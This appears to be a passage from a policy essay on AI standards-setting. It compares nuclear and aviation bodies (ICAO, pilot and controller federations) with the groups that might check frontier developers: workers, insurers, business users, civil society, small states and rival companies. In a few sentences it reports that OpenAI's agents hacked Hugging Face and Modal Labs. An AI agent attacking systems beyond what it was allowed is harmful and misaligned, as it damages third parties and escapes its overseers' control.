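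Nuclear operators have more reason to cooperate. Under American law, if an accident causes more damage than the plant's own insurance covers, every reactor owner in the country must contribute up to about $160 million per reactor. An accident can also have political consequences for operators elsewhere. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, Germany shut eight reactors almost immediately, although no German plant had been involved. Careful operators therefore want to know about careless ones, which helps explain why the industry set up its own peer reviews. But operators also share a reason to resist expensive rules.

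AI developers fall somewhere between these two industries. The attack on Hugging Face led to calls to regulate every developer, but OpenAI's competitors could also hope to win some of its customers. No law makes Anthropic pay for damage that OpenAI's agents cause. If governments created a shared fund like the American nuclear industry's, developers would have a stronger reason to watch each other.

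### What pilots and controllers bring to ICAO

Some of the best-informed critics of companies at ICAO are the companies' own employees. Thirteen pilots' associations founded the International Federation of Air Line Pilots' Associations (IFALPA) in 1948 to give pilots a formal way to deal with ICAO, according to Uniting Aviation. IFALPA has a permanent observer at the Air Navigation Commission, and its pilots also take part in the panels and working groups that write standards (IFALPA, 2025). The controllers' federation, IFATCA, has had a permanent observer there since 2001. According to *IFATCA's contribution to ICAO* (Perks, 2025), the federation represents more than 50,000 controllers and takes part in 12 panels and working groups, and airlines and air traffic control providers also have observers at the commission.

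Pilots and controllers know how a rule will work in practice. If a panel wants aircraft over the ocean to report their position more often, a controller can say whether the extra messages would overload the controllers handling them. Pilots and controllers also have a direct stake in safety, most obviously pilots, who are on board when an aircraft crashes. And they can speak fairly independently of their employers because, according to IFATCA's *ICAO Activities*, its member associations fund its post at ICAO.

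IFALPA, the international pilots' federation, firmly opposes flights with fewer than two pilots on the flight deck. This position protects its members' jobs, but it also has some support on safety grounds. In 2025 a study for EASA found that leaving one pilot alone at the controls during cruise couldn't yet be shown to be as safe as present practice.

Pilots also depend on what manufacturers tell them. Weeks after the first 737 MAX crash, pilots at American Airlines angrily asked Boeing why nobody had told them about MCAS. They understood the danger as soon as they knew the software existed. Employers can also have a larger presence at ICAO than workers do. CANSO, the association of air traffic control providers, was active in almost 50 panels and working groups (CANSO, 2021), about four times as many as the controllers are active in now.

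### Who could do the same for AI

Researchers at the developers come closest to pilots in technical knowledge, and some are already organising. In May 2026, British staff of Google DeepMind began a bid to form the first union at a frontier developer, in a dispute over military contracts (Nolan 2026, *UK-based Google DeepMind workers vote to unionize over military AI contracts*). In July, more than 1,200 employees of Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta asked the US government to help build tools for slowing AI development if this became necessary (Nolan 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi 2026) describes elite researchers leading a rebellion inside their companies.

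Company leaders supported the July statement, though, so it wasn't a rebellion. Willison counts 1,324 signatories, including Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, and thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, quotes OpenAI's own statement in support. A group that includes company leaders is unlikely to contradict their companies in a committee. Researchers who want to contradict their employer have to worry about confidentiality agreements, their shares and their jobs. Korbak, Wang and Balesni, in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, write that their dismissal left former colleagues afraid to speak.

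The newsletter Obsolete argues that AI workers' power is also temporary, because they are trying to automate their own work. If so, researchers who want a permanent voice should set up an association soon. If everyone who signed the July statement paid $200 a year, the association would raise about $265,000, enough to send one full-time representative to a standards body. The association would have to exclude senior managers, and the standards body would have to insist that employers let association members take part.

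Insurers have a different advantage, which is that accidents cost them money. This is why they have inspected steam boilers since the nineteenth century. But they base their prices mainly on past losses, and there are few records of losses from frontier AI. In late 2025 several large American insurers asked regulators to let them exclude AI-related claims from ordinary policies. Insurers that exclude these claims have little reason to attend meetings on AI standards.

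Business users have money and some technical staff. SAP, Siemens and Uber all signed the open-weights letter, so they are willing to take a public position, but the letter asks for cheap models and a choice of suppliers. A model can give its customers excellent value and still harm someone else, as happened when OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face and Modal Labs. Both companies also signed the letter, and Hugging Face's business depends on open models, so it might oppose a strict rule on them even if the rule would prevent another attack.

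Civil society groups are freer to criticise. The French group CeSIA attacked the Paris text the day after governments and companies agreed to it, according to Stanciuc. But most such groups have few technical staff and no access to unreleased models. METR and Apollo Research have the skills but get access only when developers agree.

Of the potential opponents, only states without leading developers have votes. The Dutch Ministry of Foreign Affairs lists Bahrain and Sierra Leone among the signatories of the Paris Declaration, and neither has a frontier developer to protect. Any country can also be harmed by a model that somebody else trained, as Australia was. Most of these states lack experts. Without them, a delegate can vote against a bad draft but will struggle to propose a better one. These states could pay for a shared team of experts, which would cost far less than an institute in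 each country.

### Would rivals expose each other's bad rules?

Elon Musk thinks competitors would make better examiners than governments. In an interview that Huamani quotes, he suggested giving competitors "a week or two" to review each new model, because they have "an incentive to keep the others honest". They also have the knowledge to check each other's claims. If OpenAI tells a committee that a long hacking test gives unreliable results, Google can check by running the test on its own unreleased model. For some questions about the newest models, a rival's review may be the only alternative to relying on the company's own word.

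AI developers already draw attention to their rivals' models. *Anthropic's open-weights silence after its own Fable 5 ban* (Constantin, 2026) recounts that when the US government restricted Anthropic's Fable 5 in June 2026, Anthropic publicly said that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had the same capability. This gave officials useful information about OpenAI's model, but Anthropic was using it to argue against the restriction. A company that informs on a competitor may want the same freedom for itself rather than stricter rules for both. It may also exaggerate, and other delegates would need their own experts to notice.

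Rivalry among developers can expose self-interested proposals. Suppose three companies on a committee are arguing over the biology-test score that should trigger costly safeguards, and their unreleased models score 68, 74 and 80. The first company proposes a threshold of 70, which would burden both its competitors. The second proposes 75 and the third 85. As they attack each other's numbers, the committee learns that each company chose a threshold its own model would not reach. It would not have learned this from a single developer.

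But suppose the danger actually starts at 65. All three companies would have to pay for safeguards at that threshold, so none of them proposes it, and the committee chooses only between 70, 75 and 85. Rivalry can lead developers to expose a rule that favours one of them, but it gives none of them a reason to object to a rule that is too weak for all of them. Somebody else would have to propose 65, with enough evidence to defend it against all three companies.
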